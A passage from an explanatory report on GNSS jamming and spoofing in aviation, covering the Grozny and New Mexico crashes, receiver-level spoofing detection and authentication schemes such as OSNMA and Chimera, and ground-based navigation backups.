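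The aircraft did lose its ADS-B positions, but no public evidence shows that the air defence crew used ADS-B to identify aircraft. Relying on it would have been risky, because a drone could broadcast an airliner's identity. The airliner also had a transponder, which can answer radar queries without GPS, and the tower knew which flight it was. Even if the air defence crew did rely on ADS-B, they might have fired anyway:

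chance the claim is right = chance they relied on ADS-B × chance that a position would have stopped them firing

If each chance were 50%, for example, the claim would have a 25% chance of being right. If the missile was aimed at a drone nearby, identifying the airliner might have made no difference.

In recorded calls, controllers were passing on an order to close the airspace around Grozny from 05:15, about a minute and a half after the first bang. An earlier closure might have kept the airliner away. A working group in the Kazakh investigation is examining how the civil and military authorities coordinated and how they assessed the risk of flying near a conflict zone.

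A stronger argument is that jamming mattered because it delayed the landing. With GPS, the crew could have flown a precise approach and would probably have landed on the first attempt, about 20 minutes before the strike. Azerbaijan's transport ministry blamed the failed landing on poor weather, according to Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation*. Both explanations can be true, because crews need precise guidance to land in low cloud.

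Jamming was a necessary condition for the crash if either the delay or the failure to identify the aircraft was:

| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The aircraft lost both GPS receivers | Established by the flight recorder and radio calls |
| Russian jamming caused the loss | Very likely, but investigators have not named a source |
| The loss prevented a landing before the strike | Probable, together with low cloud and the missing ILS |
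| Missing ADS-B led Russian forces to fire | Not established |
| A Russian warhead damaged the aircraft | Acknowledged by Russia; Kazakhstan could not establish the warhead's origin |
| The damage disabled the flight controls | Established by the flight recorder and wreckage |

Jamming therefore probably helped to keep the airliner over Grozny until the strike. Blaming it for the 38 deaths would overstate its role, because someone decided to fire the warhead that disabled the aircraft. Kazakhstan's only safety recommendation so far is that authorities and airlines assess the risk of flying to regions where aircraft lose GPS. The report gives no reason for this advice, as TASS's *Kazakhstan advises assessing risks of flights* notes, so the advice is not a finding about the cause.

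### The New Mexico air ambulance

The second aircraft was a Beech C90, a small twin-engine turboprop. Its two pilots and two flight nurses were flying from Roswell to Sierra Blanca Regional Airport, near Ruidoso, to collect a patient. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed timeline.

The crew's briefing included a notice that a military jamming test could make GPS unavailable. At 10,000 feet the affected area extended 240 nautical miles (444 kilometres) from its centre, and the test was due to end at 00:29 local time. The briefing also included a notice that the automatic weather station at Sierra Blanca was out of service.

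The broken weather station mattered because a barometric altimeter must be set to the local air pressure. If the setting is wrong by one hectopascal, the displayed altitude is wrong by about 8 metres. The airport had two published instrument approaches, one using ILS and one using GPS, and the charts prohibited both if the crew could not get the local setting. The briefing contained no weather report or forecast for the airport.

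The aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 on 13 May. The night was clear but moonless. Its recorded ADS-B reports came every two or three seconds until 23:58:39, when they dropped to about one a minute.

At 00:00:26 a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet (305 metres) above their assigned altitude of 12,000 feet. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller gave them one and asked which approach they wanted. They chose the GPS approach, but soon changed to the ILS because they had no GPS.

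At 00:01:17 the controller phoned a supervisor and asked for the military to stop jamming. The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05. In the meantime, three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one needed extra help to identify a ground beacon. The air ambulance flew north for about 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) on the controller's heading, towards the ILS approach. At 00:07:34 the ADS-B reports returned to their normal rate.

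At 00:08:06, about 31 miles northeast of the airport, the crew reported "a visual on Ruidoso". Another radio call blocked theirs, so they repeated it and said they could continue visually. The controller cleared them for a visual approach, which made them responsible for avoiding the terrain. They acknowledged the clearance and made no further calls.

The aircraft turned southwest towards the airport. The Capitan Mountains, up to 10,201 feet (3,109 metres) high, lay between them. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that the aircraft was on a visual approach and that jamming could resume. The ADS-B reports became sparse again at 00:10:27, and the aircraft began to descend at about the same time.

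It had been flying at about 12,600 feet, enough to clear the summit by 2,400 feet (730 metres). By 00:14:45 it was at 9,400 feet. It then climbed for about 40 seconds and hit the mountain at an elevation of about 9,950 feet (3,030 metres). The impact started a forest fire.

### Did the crew have other safe options?

John Cox, a retired airline pilot, thought jamming alone could not explain the crash because losing GPS should not make an aircraft crash. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) said the pilots should have been able to land by sight or with ground aids, and that the notice should have prepared them to do so.

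The ILS was a weaker option than this suggests, because the missing altimeter setting ruled out both the ILS and the GPS approach. In the NTSB's account of the radio calls, no one raises this problem. The crew could still have stayed at 12,600 feet until they were past the mountains, asked for more headings, or returned to Roswell, where the sky was clear and visibility was 10 miles.

Cox also asked why anyone who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. But the crew had reported seeing Ruidoso, not the runway, and on a moonless night a town's lights are visible from much farther away than an unlit mountain is. The UK Flight Safety Committee's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026) treats the crash as controlled flight into terrain, meaning the crew flew an aircraft under their control into the ground.

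The opposing view is that a military test should not have put the crew in that position. They learned of the mission less than an hour before take-off, and the jamming removed a familiar aid on a dark night near mountains. The jamming resumed about five minutes before the crash, while the mountains were still ahead of them and 19 minutes before the test was due to end. Steve Arroyo, a former airline pilot, told the Associated Press that conventional navigation may not keep an aircraft within the narrow margins that GPS allows.

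UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes earlier near-misses caused by jamming around White Sands Missile Range. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests there, explained that some tests involve spoofing. The Army surrounds the range with jammers to drown out the false signals before they can mislead civil aircraft. This protects crews from a false position but leaves them without GPS. It is not publicly known whether the test on the night of the crash involved spoofing. The Army declined to comment on the NTSB report, according to KVIA's *Military GPS jamming linked to deadly plane crash in Capitan Mountains area* (2026).

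The crew may have had a safe way to continue, and the test may still have created an unnecessary risk. The notice warned the crew about the danger, but it did not require the military to wait until the aircraft had landed.

### What jamming contributed in New Mexico

Nobody has officially determined the cause of the crash, and the Associated Press reported that the final NTSB report was due in 2027. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) states that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, which is a narrower claim than saying it contributed to the crash. The Texas laboratory describes the preliminary report as the first in which the NTSB treated jamming as a factor, but the report describes what happened without making a finding about the cause. Walsh (2026), in *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*,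 also stresses that the findings are preliminary.

For jamming to have been necessary, it must have led to the visual approach or removed something that would have kept the aircraft clear of the mountain:

| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Military jamming caused the first loss of GPS | Strongly supported by the timing and three other aircraft's reports |
| The loss led the crew to choose a visual approach | Not established; the missing weather data also ruled out both instrument approaches |
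| Jamming affected the aircraft again during the descent | Likely, because the ADS-B reports became sparse again |
| Working GPS would have kept the crew clear of the mountain | Unknown |
| The aircraft hit the mountain during the visual approach | Established |

Whether the jamming contributed to the crash may depend on whether GPS would have helped the crew avoid the mountain. With GPS, a moving map might have shown them where it was, and a terrain warning system might have alerted them in time. The preliminary report does not describe the aircraft's terrain warning equipment or record whether an alarm sounded. An alarm, a glimpse of the ground or something else could have caused the final climb.

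How completely the aircraft lost GPS is also uncertain. A separate flight tracker on board recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, including while the crew had no GPS. Its receiver may have been less exposed to the jamming, but the NTSB does not explain the difference. The crew did not report losing GPS again after the jamming resumed, but by then they were making no calls.

In both crashes, an ILS could have guided the aircraft precisely to the runway without satellites. At Grozny it had been out of service for almost six months, and at Sierra Blanca the crew could not use it without a local altimeter setting. The lack of this backup made the jamming more dangerous and was part of the cause of both crashes.

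## Spoofing detection and signal authentication in receivers, up to 2026

A receiver that resisted jamming might have kept GPS available to the crews at Grozny and in New Mexico, and one that recognised spoofing could have warned the crews over Iraq. Armed forces have used such equipment for decades, but most airliners lack it. Stanisak and Musmann (2026), in *GNSS Anti-Jam Systems for Civil Aviation*, explain that aircraft receivers usually process only the original civil GPS signal, on the L1 frequency. The certification standards for these receivers do not require testing against deliberate interference.

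Each defence relies on something that a spoofer finds hard to copy, such as the direction a signal comes from or a secret key. An attacker who copies it will get past that defence, so a receiver needs several.

### Signal power and noise

The simplest checks compare the total radio power in the band with how clearly each satellite's signal stands out from the noise. Kriezis and colleagues did this with a low-cost receiver in Norway. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) suggest this comparison and a search for a second match to each satellite's code, which can appear because the real signal still reaches the antenna after a spoofer has captured the receiver.

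Power checks can miss a low-power takeover like the one the Texas team demonstrated in 2008. The noise in a typical GPS band is about 55 times stronger than one satellite's signal. If a spoofer imitates ten satellites at twice their real strength, the total power in the band rises by only about 30%. The receiver in Norway gave an alert at a 56% rise, and a lower threshold would have caused more false alarms.

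*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (Li, Villa and colleagues, 2025) proposed banking the aircraft to make false signals easier to recognise. When an aircraft banks left, the antenna on its roof tilts left, so signals from satellites on that side should become stronger and those from the other side weaker. But false signals from a single transmitter should all change in the same way.

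The team tested this on the ground by placing a receiver on foam blocks, first level and then tilted 45 degrees to each side, for a minute at a time. Under open sky, some satellites' signals grew steadily stronger as the antenna tilted from left to right, while others grew weaker. For the spoofing test, they put the receiver in a shielded enclosure and used a GPS simulator.

The spoofing result is hard to interpret. The paper describes the false signals as strongest when the antenna was level, but elsewhere as almost equally strong in every position. It also states that the simulator fed the receiver through a cable, so tilting the antenna should have made no difference. The study therefore supports the expected pattern for real signals better than it shows that the method detects false ones. Airliners also usually bank less than 45 degrees, which would weaken the pattern.

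Expensive receivers for surveying and flight testing often include power checks and filters against common kinds of interference. Stanisak and Musmann write that aircraft navigation receivers don't use such filters, because the standards don't cover them.

### Direction of arrival

Two antennas side by side can measure a signal's direction without banking. Unless the signal arrives at right angles to the line between them, it reaches one antenna slightly before the other. The difference, as a fraction of a wave, is:

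phase difference = (D / λ) · cos θ

D is the distance between the antennas, λ the wavelength and θ the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining them. The wavelength on L1 is about 19 centimetres. If the antennas are 9.5 centimetres apart, a signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same time, and a signal at 60 degrees to the line reaches them a quarter of a wave apart. Signals from eight real satellites spread across the sky show a range of phase differences. If all eight signals show the same quarter-wave difference, they almost certainly come from one transmitter.

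This check works even if the false signals have perfect timing and contents. Liu and Papadimitratos warn that a sophisticated attacker can imitate the expected directions. Doing this to an airliner would require several transmitters in the right places relative to a fast-moving aircraft, which would be far harder than ordinary broadcast spoofing.

### Antennas that suppress interference

An antenna with several elements, called a controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), can also block the unwanted signal. A control unit delays and combines the signals from the elements so that those from an interferer's direction cancel out. An antenna with n elements can suppress up to n − 1 interferers, so one with four elements can suppress up to three.

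*GNSS integrity* (Lapeyrade, 2025) describes a four-element antenna that Airbus flew on a development aircraft at Norway's Jammertest. The antenna can weaken an interfering signal by 20 to 40 decibels, a factor of 100 to 10,000. A reduction of 20 decibels has the same effect as moving the transmitter ten times farther away.

Aerodata, the German company where Stanisak and Musmann work, installed a controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) on an aircraft that inspects ground navigation aids. On test flights through an area where aircraft usually lose GPS, one of the aircraft's two navigation receivers used the CRPA and the other used an ordinary antenna. GPS was available about 99% of the time with the CRPA. The company does not give the figure for the ordinary antenna or the strength of the jamming, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

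EASA approved the installation for pilots to use during jamming, which Aerodata describes as the first such approval for a civil aircraft anywhere. Because there was no standard for certifying the antenna, the company compared the risk of using uncertified equipment with the risk of losing GPS and the systems that depend on it.

The approval does not show that the antenna would stop spoofing. A control unit that detects unusually strong signals can suppress a powerful spoofer, but may miss one whose signals are as faint as the real ones. The antenna can also suppress only a limited number of jammers in different directions at once.

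Public prices for an airliner installation are hard to find. Besides the antenna and its control unit, an airline must pay for structural work on the fuselage, testing and approval for each aircraft type. Governments also restrict exports of the more capable models because of their military uses, although Stanisak and Musmann report that these restrictions are easing.

### Comparison with inertial data

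An inertial system can expose a false position because it senses how the aircraft really moved. The navigation computer predicts the next position from the inertial data and subtracts it from the position that the satellite receiver measures. The difference, r, is never exactly zero, because both positions contain errors. A statistical test determines whether it is too large to be an ordinary error:

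d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is a column of differences, one for each direction, and rᵀ is r written as a row. S is the expected covariance of r, a table of how large the differences normally are and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which large errors are normal. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no spoofing, d² follows a chi-square distribution. Engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate and use this distribution to find the matching threshold.

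In one dimension, the formula becomes d² = r² / S. Suppose the difference normally has a standard deviation of 20 metres, so S is 400. For one false alarm per thousand tests, the threshold is 10.8, which corresponds to a difference of about 66 metres.

If a spoofer suddenly moves the satellite position by 1,800 metres, d² is 1,800² / 400, or 8,100. The alarm sounds at once.

The test can miss a slow drift. Suppose the false position moves at 0.5 metres per second, the rate at which the Texas team first misled the yacht. The computer runs the test every second, then moves its own estimate a tenth of the way towards the satellite position. The estimate soon trails the false position by about 5 metres, because a tenth of that gap equals the half metre that the false position moves each second. The test value is then only 5² / 400, or 0.06. After an hour, the estimate is about 1,800 metres wrong,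 but the test has raised no alarm. In this simple model, a steady drift must exceed about 6.6 metres per second to trigger one.

An inertial position computed without satellite data is a better reference, but it drifts. Dubois, in *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing*, puts the typical drift at 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) per hour. If the standard deviation after an hour is half that, a difference of 1,800 metres gives a test value of about 0.9, so the spoofing still passes the test.

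Lowering the threshold would catch slower drifts but cause more false alarms. Even one false alarm per thousand tests means 3.6 an hour if the computer tests every second. Raising the threshold to 23.9 reduces the rate to one in a million, or about one every 12 days of flying, but increases the smallest jump it detects from 66 to 98 metres. Even at that rate, 10,000 aircraft in the air would together produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds. These rates assume that the tests are independent, but real errors last for several seconds, so false alarms would tend to come in groups.

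The rates also depend on S being right. If the real errors are twice as large as S implies, a threshold meant to give false alarms in 0.1% of tests gives them in 10%. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) lists several sources of such errors, including bending of the airframe between the antenna and the inertial unit.

Honeywell's monitor compares the distance from each satellite, as well as the final position, with the inertial prediction. It repeats the check with a different satellite left out each time. If an unreasonable distance remains whichever satellite is left out, more than one distance must be wrong, which suggests spoofing. RAIM misses this because it compares the satellites only with each other. After an alarm, the system ignores the satellites and continues on inertial data.

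Honeywell tested the monitor in simulations of straight and level flight at 380 locations. It reliably detected sudden jumps in position of at least 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres). When the false position moved away at a constant speed, that speed had to reach about 50 metres per second for the monitor to meet its 99% target. Results were weakest for gradual attacks, which were already known to be difficult to detect. In the hardest test, the false position accelerated gradually away from the true one, and the success rate was 93%. The simulations used a small, light inertial unit, so a larger airliner system with less drift might do better.

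The German manufacturer LITEF sells an inertial system, the LCR-110, that can detect position jumps of 1 nautical mile within three to six seconds. By then, false data has already entered the system. If a computer moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the false position every second, a 1-nautical-mile jump shifts the estimate by about 41% of that distance, or 760 metres, after five seconds. LITEF plans to remove the false data afterwards and is studying how to detect jumps as small as 0.1 nautical miles.

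Many airliners already have the sensors for this check but not the software. Honeywell says it is adding the new technology to its inertial products for certification "in the coming years".

### How Galileo authenticates its data

All of these methods look for signs that a signal is false. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) instead gives a receiver cryptographic proof that the satellites' orbit and clock data are genuine. Galileo broadcasts the proof in its ordinary civil signal, and a receiver needs no secret key to check it.

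Galileo sends its data in blocks of 30 seconds, and the proof takes three of them:

1. In the first block, a satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data.
2. In the next block, it broadcasts a tag, a 40-bit number that Galileo calculates from the data and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker has about one chance in a trillion of guessing the tag.
3. In the third block, Galileo releases the key. The receiver uses it to calculate the tag from the data it stored, and accepts the data if the result matches.

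Some satellites do not broadcast authentication tags, so others broadcast tags for them. According to *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026), the service is meant to provide tags for at least four satellites in view, enough to compute a position.

The receiver must also check that the released key came from Galileo. It does this with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. Each key is the hash of the one released after it:

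Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁)

Galileo creates the chain of keys in advance, starting with the last key, and computes each earlier key from the next one using a function, F. F combines the later key with the time and a fixed pattern, applies the hash function and keeps the first 128 bits. Galileo then releases the keys in the opposite order. If a receiver has already verified key 100 and now receives key 103, it applies F three times. If the result is key 100, the new key is genuine. An attacker who knows key 103 can't work out key 104, because that would mean reversing the hash function. The root key, at the beginning of the chain, has a digital signature, which the receiver checks using a public key.

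Once Galileo has released a key, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data. The receiver must therefore check that each tag arrived before its key was released. For normal tags, this requires the receiver's clock to be within 15 seconds of Galileo's time. For slower tags, whose keys come five minutes later, the clock can be off by up to 165 seconds.

The clock must not depend on the signals it helps check. If a spoofer sets it back by several minutes, an old key can seem new. Spoofing has shifted some aircraft clocks by hours. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) suggests that aircraft could use a stable clock and set it from a secure source during periodic maintenance. A clock that drifts by one part in a million takes about 174 days to be wrong by 15 seconds.

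### Why delayed signals still pass

OSNMA authenticates the data a satellite sent but not the signal's arrival time. A meaconer rebroadcasts the data, tags and keys unchanged, so every cryptographic check succeeds. The clock check also misses the delay, because it allows an error of 15 seconds and an extra 30 kilometres adds only 100 microseconds. An attacker who delays each satellite's signal by a different amount can also change the computed position without altering any data.

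The European Union's guidelines state that a position computed from OSNMA data is not itself authenticated. *Development of an OSNMA user implementation* (Damy, 2026) repeats this and recommends combining OSNMA with other checks. One such check uses the OSNMA tags and keys, whose bits an attacker can't predict. To imitate the signal without a delay, the attacker has to guess each bit before receiving it, and the receiver can look for the resulting errors.

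OSNMA would still be useful against the spoofing that airliners have encountered. A spoofer that invents satellite orbits can't produce valid tags for them, so the receiver could reject the data before storing it. That would prevent the lasting faults that false orbits may cause when they stay in a receiver's memory. But current airliner receivers do not use Galileo, and OSNMA does not yet cover GPS data. A receiver that used both would also need a rule for handling failed authentication. If it fell back on unauthenticated GPS, an attacker could jam Galileo's signals and forge GPS signals.

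### Chimera and other authentication schemes

GPS has no equivalent service, but the US Air Force has developed a design called Chimera for a newer civil signal, L1C. Chimera signs the data and replaces small parts of the code that the receiver uses to measure distance with marks, whose positions depend on a key released later. The receiver records the signal and checks the positions of the marks once it has the key. A spoofer that generates its own signal can't know where to put them. The check takes about three minutes using the broadcast signal alone, or seconds if the receiver gets keys through another channel, such as the internet.

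Galileo is developing a similar check, the Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts the code of a separate signal, E6-C. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, receivers will download parts of that code over the internet in advance, in a form that only future OSNMA keys can decrypt. After Galileo releases the key, the receiver can search its recording of the signal for the code and measure the distance to the satellite.

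Both schemes make it much harder to fabricate a ranging signal, but a meaconer can still copy the complete signal and send it late. To detect this, the receiver needs an independent clock accurate enough to reveal the delay, or another check, such as the direction the signal comes from. The Galileo service also uses the E6 frequency, which airliners' receivers are not built for.

Satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS), such as America's WAAS and Europe's EGNOS, broadcast corrections to GPS and warnings of faulty satellites. Their messages have no authentication, so a spoofer could forge them. Most proposals would authenticate the messages with keys released afterwards, as OSNMA does. But on a precision approach, the warning of a satellite fault must reach the crew within about six seconds, so the receiver has to act on it immediately and authenticate it later. Lapeyrade lists authenticated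 SBAS as a long-term measure. It would authenticate the corrections but not the GPS signals they correct.

| Scheme | What a receiver can authenticate | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Galileo navigation data | In service since July 2025 |
| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | Distance measurements on E6-C | In testing |
| Chimera | GPS data and distance measurements on L1C | Experimental; a US test satellite launched in August 2025 |
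| SBAS authentication | Corrections and fault warnings | Under development |

### What is available in late 2026

Road vehicles are the first large group of OSNMA users. Since December 2025, new trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a recorder that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* reports almost complete worldwide coverage and notes that many receivers need only new software. Simon's plans for the service include authenticating the GPS data on L1.

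Aviation is much further behind. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* reports that ICAO has begun standardising OSNMA for future aircraft. Airbus tested OSNMA at Jammertest in 2025 with an off-the-shelf receiver that showed its results on the crew's tablet, separate from the aircraft's certified navigation equipment.

The next generation of aircraft receivers will use two frequencies and several satellite constellations. ED-259B, the new version of their European standard, is due for public consultation in 2026 or 2027, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). The standard will require receivers to recover once they leave an area of interference, which would address the faults that have continued for hours after spoofing. A separate working group has only just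 begun to study controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) for aviation.

Some developers are trying to warn crews without changing the certified receiver. JASPER, an ESA-supported project, is developing an add-on for the Airbus A320 that detects jamming and spoofing. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports that the team presented the results of its first phase on 22 October 2026 and that the warnings will appear on the electronic flight bag, the crew's tablet. The device builds on a receiver that the German Aerospace Center has tested in flight. It could give the crew a reason to disconnect GPS early, but it would not correct a false position or stop it from reaching other systems.

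ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* states that no robust receiver technology has yet qualified for commercial aviation. Aerodata's approval is a partial exception because it covers an antenna system on specialised aircraft. The company is preparing versions for other aircraft types.

### Will spoofers simply copy the new signals?

The main objection to adding frequencies and constellations is that their codes are public too. A receiver that compares GPS with Galileo can catch a spoofer that imitates only GPS, but test equipment can already generate signals for several constellations at once. Military spoofers also have a strong reason to imitate several constellations, because the drones they target can use the same satellites. An airliner could then receive a full set of false signals that agree with one another.

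The extra signals would still help in the meantime, although the objection is right about the long term. An attacker would need to cover more frequencies and keep all the false signals consistent, and any mistake could reveal the attack to the receiver. With authentication, an attacker could still generate Galileo's public code, but could not produce a valid tag for false data before Galileo releases the key. The attacker would have to rebroadcast real signals instead, which makes the attack easier to detect by checking the direction the signals come from or comparing them with inertial data.

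Slow replacement of receivers is a more serious problem. *Detecting GNSS misbehavior leveraging secure heterogeneous time sources* (2023) points out that cryptographic protection will probably arrive with new receivers and leave those already in use unprotected. In June 2026 LITEF expected its next receiver to take five or six years to develop and certify, so it may not be ready before 2031. EASA and EUROCONTROL place upgrades to aircraft navigation systems after 2030 and give no completion date.

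Airlines then have to install the equipment. If they got new receivers only with new aircraft and replaced 4% of the fleet each year, about half the fleet would still have the old ones after 12 years. Requiring retrofits would be faster, as the FAA's 2030 deadline for radio altimeters shows, but regulators can't do that for satellite receivers until a standard is finished. Software that makes existing inertial systems reject sudden jumps could reach airliners sooner and would protect them against the crude broadcast spoofing they encounter most often.

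## Navigating without satellites: old ground aids and new sensors

Most airliners will not get improved satellite receivers for years, and a strong enough jammer could still prevent even the improved receivers from calculating a position. Crews would then need a source of position that does not depend on satellites, such as ground beacons. For two decades, aviation authorities planned to close many of these beacons.

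### The plan to retire the beacons

The FAA never carried out its 1996 plan to rely on GPS alone, but in 2011 it announced plans to reduce its nearly 1,000 VOR beacons to a minimum network. It hoped to remove up to half. More than 95% had outlived their economic service life, according to *Flying*, and replacing them would have cost $1 billion. After objections from AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, the FAA reduced the planned closures from about 500 to 308 (AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs* describes the negotiations).

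European countries were also closing VORs and DME stations to save money, but interference changed their plans. RNT Foundation's *Europe establishing VOR & DME MON to combat GNSS interference* (2025) reports that Europe now wants a much larger minimum network by 2030 than it had previously planned. ICAO's *Safeguarding Navigational Safety and Operational Resilience Amidst Increasing GNSS Interference*, a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, called for re-evaluating closures in that region, including those of landing systems.

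Natural events can also interrupt satellite guidance. On 21 January 2026, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere stopped WAAS, the American GPS correction system, from providing vertical guidance anywhere in its service area.

### Position from two distances

The most useful beacons for airliners are DME stations. Each distance places the aircraft on a circle around a station, and two circles cross at two points. If station A is at the origin and station B lies a distance b along the x-axis, the aircraft's coordinates are:

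x = (d_A² − d_B² + b²) / (2b)

y = ±√(d_A² − x²)

If the stations are 60 nautical miles apart and the aircraft is 50 from each, x is 30 and y is either 40 or −40. The flight management system (FMS) chooses the point nearer its previous estimate, or uses a third station if that estimate is unreliable.

The accuracy depends on the angle α between the directions to the two stations:

position error ≈ √2 × distance error / sin α

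EUROCONTROL's *GNSS RFI Solutions* reports that measured errors in distances from DME (distance measuring equipment) are below 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) about 95% of the time. In the example, the lines from the aircraft to the two stations meet at an angle α of 74 degrees, and the position error is about 0.15 nautical miles. At 30 degrees the error is 0.28 nautical miles, close to the limit of 0.3 that EUROCONTROL gives for positions from two DME stations.

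A VOR is less accurate at long range. A one-degree error in bearing becomes a position error of 1 nautical mile at 57 nautical miles from the station. VORs still matter to light aircraft, which often lack the computer needed to combine DME distances.

Neither system authenticates its signals, so an attacker could forge them as well as jam them. But DME stations use different channels, so forging a consistent position would require spoofing at least two stations at once.

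Berz (2026), in *GNSS RFI Mitigation*, reports that over 90% of commercial flights can navigate with two DME stations. Using more stations, perhaps with inertial data, could make DME accurate enough for some approaches. Revised standards for this are due in late 2027.

### The American and European networks

The US minimum network should let an aircraft fly from one VOR to the next at 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) or more above the ground. The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* also provides for an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) where a crew can land without GPS, DME or radar. For an aircraft at 5,000 feet, a VOR's radio horizon is about 87 nautical miles away, but mountains can block the signal at much shorter distances.

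According to *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026), the FAA had closed 215 of the 303 VORs on its closure list by April 2026. It planned to end the closures that July, partly for lack of money, and to keep more VORs than it had intended. But more than 700 VORs need upkeep, most of the FAA's beacons are over 30 years old, and it has no contract to buy new VORs. One option is to take parts from other stations.

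The coverage also has gaps. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to the agency's charting group, attributes them to the programme's early end and to coverage that test flights found was weaker than expected. It suggests shading the gaps on pilots' charts because the pattern is too complex for pilots to work out.

The FAA is adding about 123 DME stations. It expects to complete coverage for cruising aircraft in fiscal year 2027 and around the busiest airports in 2035. It will keep the instrument landing system (ILS) at airports with commercial flights, but wants to remove some from small airports where most aircraft can fly satellite approaches. Removing the ILS at the small airport where the New Mexico air ambulance was heading would leave pilots with no published instrument approach they could use during jamming.

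EUROCONTROL wants to define a resilient European navigation network by 2030 and help countries complete it by 2040 (Dubois, *Eurocontrol To Define Resilient Navigation Infrastructure By 2030*). DME coverage is already good on most European routes and around major airports, but EASA and EUROCONTROL warn that ground aids are scarce in some areas. Severe interference has also disrupted the flights that check the beacons' accuracy.

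Countries also disagree about what a minimum network is for. CANSO found that some want only enough beacons for aircraft to reach an airport and land, while others want normal service to continue. EUROCONTROL's *Minimum Operating Network Concept and Design Criteria* defines the network as one that maintains safety but not necessarily full capacity, so a network that meets this definition could still leave many flights delayed.

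### How long inertial navigation lasts

Between beacons, and over most of the ocean, an airliner depends on its inertial reference system (IRS). Ben Mohr of Honeywell told Aviation Week that it can work without GPS for "quite extended periods". How long depends on the drift, the starting error and the accuracy the flight needs:

time available = (tolerance − starting error) / drift rate

If an aircraft's position estimate starts out exact and drifts by 1 nautical mile per hour, the aircraft stays within a route tolerance of 2 nautical miles for two hours. It stays within an approach tolerance of 0.3 nautical miles for only 18 minutes. If the drift is 2 nautical miles per hour, both times halve.

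An error in the starting position shortens or eliminates these times. If that position is wrong by 1.5 nautical miles, the aircraft stays within the route tolerance for 30 minutes but is already outside the approach tolerance. After a spoofing jump of 60 nautical miles, the position from a hybrid IRS may be outside both tolerances before the system begins to drift.

False satellite data can also corrupt the system's estimate of speed. An error of 10 knots adds 10 nautical miles of position error every hour. Combined with normal drift of 1 nautical mile per hour, the position error reaches the route tolerance in 11 minutes.

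The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. Real drift also rises and falls over a cycle of about 84 minutes. But the tolerance has to cover the autopilot's deviation from the route as well as the navigation error, so the time available may be shorter.

ICAO (2026) published an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that were spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74% reported good position integrity again after leaving the affected area, but about 10% were still broadcasting the lowest integrity value when they entered oceanic airspace. Those crews had few or no beacons ahead to correct an inertial position.

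### New radio signals

eLoran is a modernised version of Loran-C, the long-range system that the Volpe Center considered as a backup in 2001. Its ground stations transmit synchronised pulses at 100 kilohertz. A receiver measures their arrival times and solves for its own clock error, as a GPS receiver does, so three stations give it a horizontal position and the time.

At this frequency the waves are 3 kilometres long, compared with 19 centimetres for GPS. They follow the curve of the Earth, so one station can serve users more than 1,000 kilometres away, even those close to the ground. An efficient antenna for such long waves is very tall, which makes a long-range jammer hard to hide, but a spoofer could still deceive a nearby receiver.

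A US government evaluation in 2004 concluded that modernised Loran could meet the 0.3-nautical-mile approach tolerance, but the United States switched off Loran-C in 2010. Airliners do not carry eLoran receivers.

LDACS, a planned digital data link for aircraft, could also be used for navigation. An aircraft would calculate its position by timing signals from several LDACS ground stations at known locations. The signals reach only to the horizon, and Berz considers the navigation function less mature than improved DME. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect any deployment between 2030 and 2040.

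They give the same period for navigation by low-orbit satellites. A satellite 1,000 kilometres away is about a twentieth as far away as a GPS satellite, so with equal transmitter power its signal arrives about 400 times stronger. Watt for watt, the signal from a jammer 200 kilometres from the aircraft would still arrive about 25 times stronger than the satellite's, compared with 10,000 times stronger than a GPS signal. Low-orbit satellites would therefore make jamming harder but not impossible, and their signals would need authentication to resist forgery.

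### Terrain, stars and cameras

Terrain matching compares the shape of the ground with a stored map:

ground elevation = aircraft altitude − height above ground

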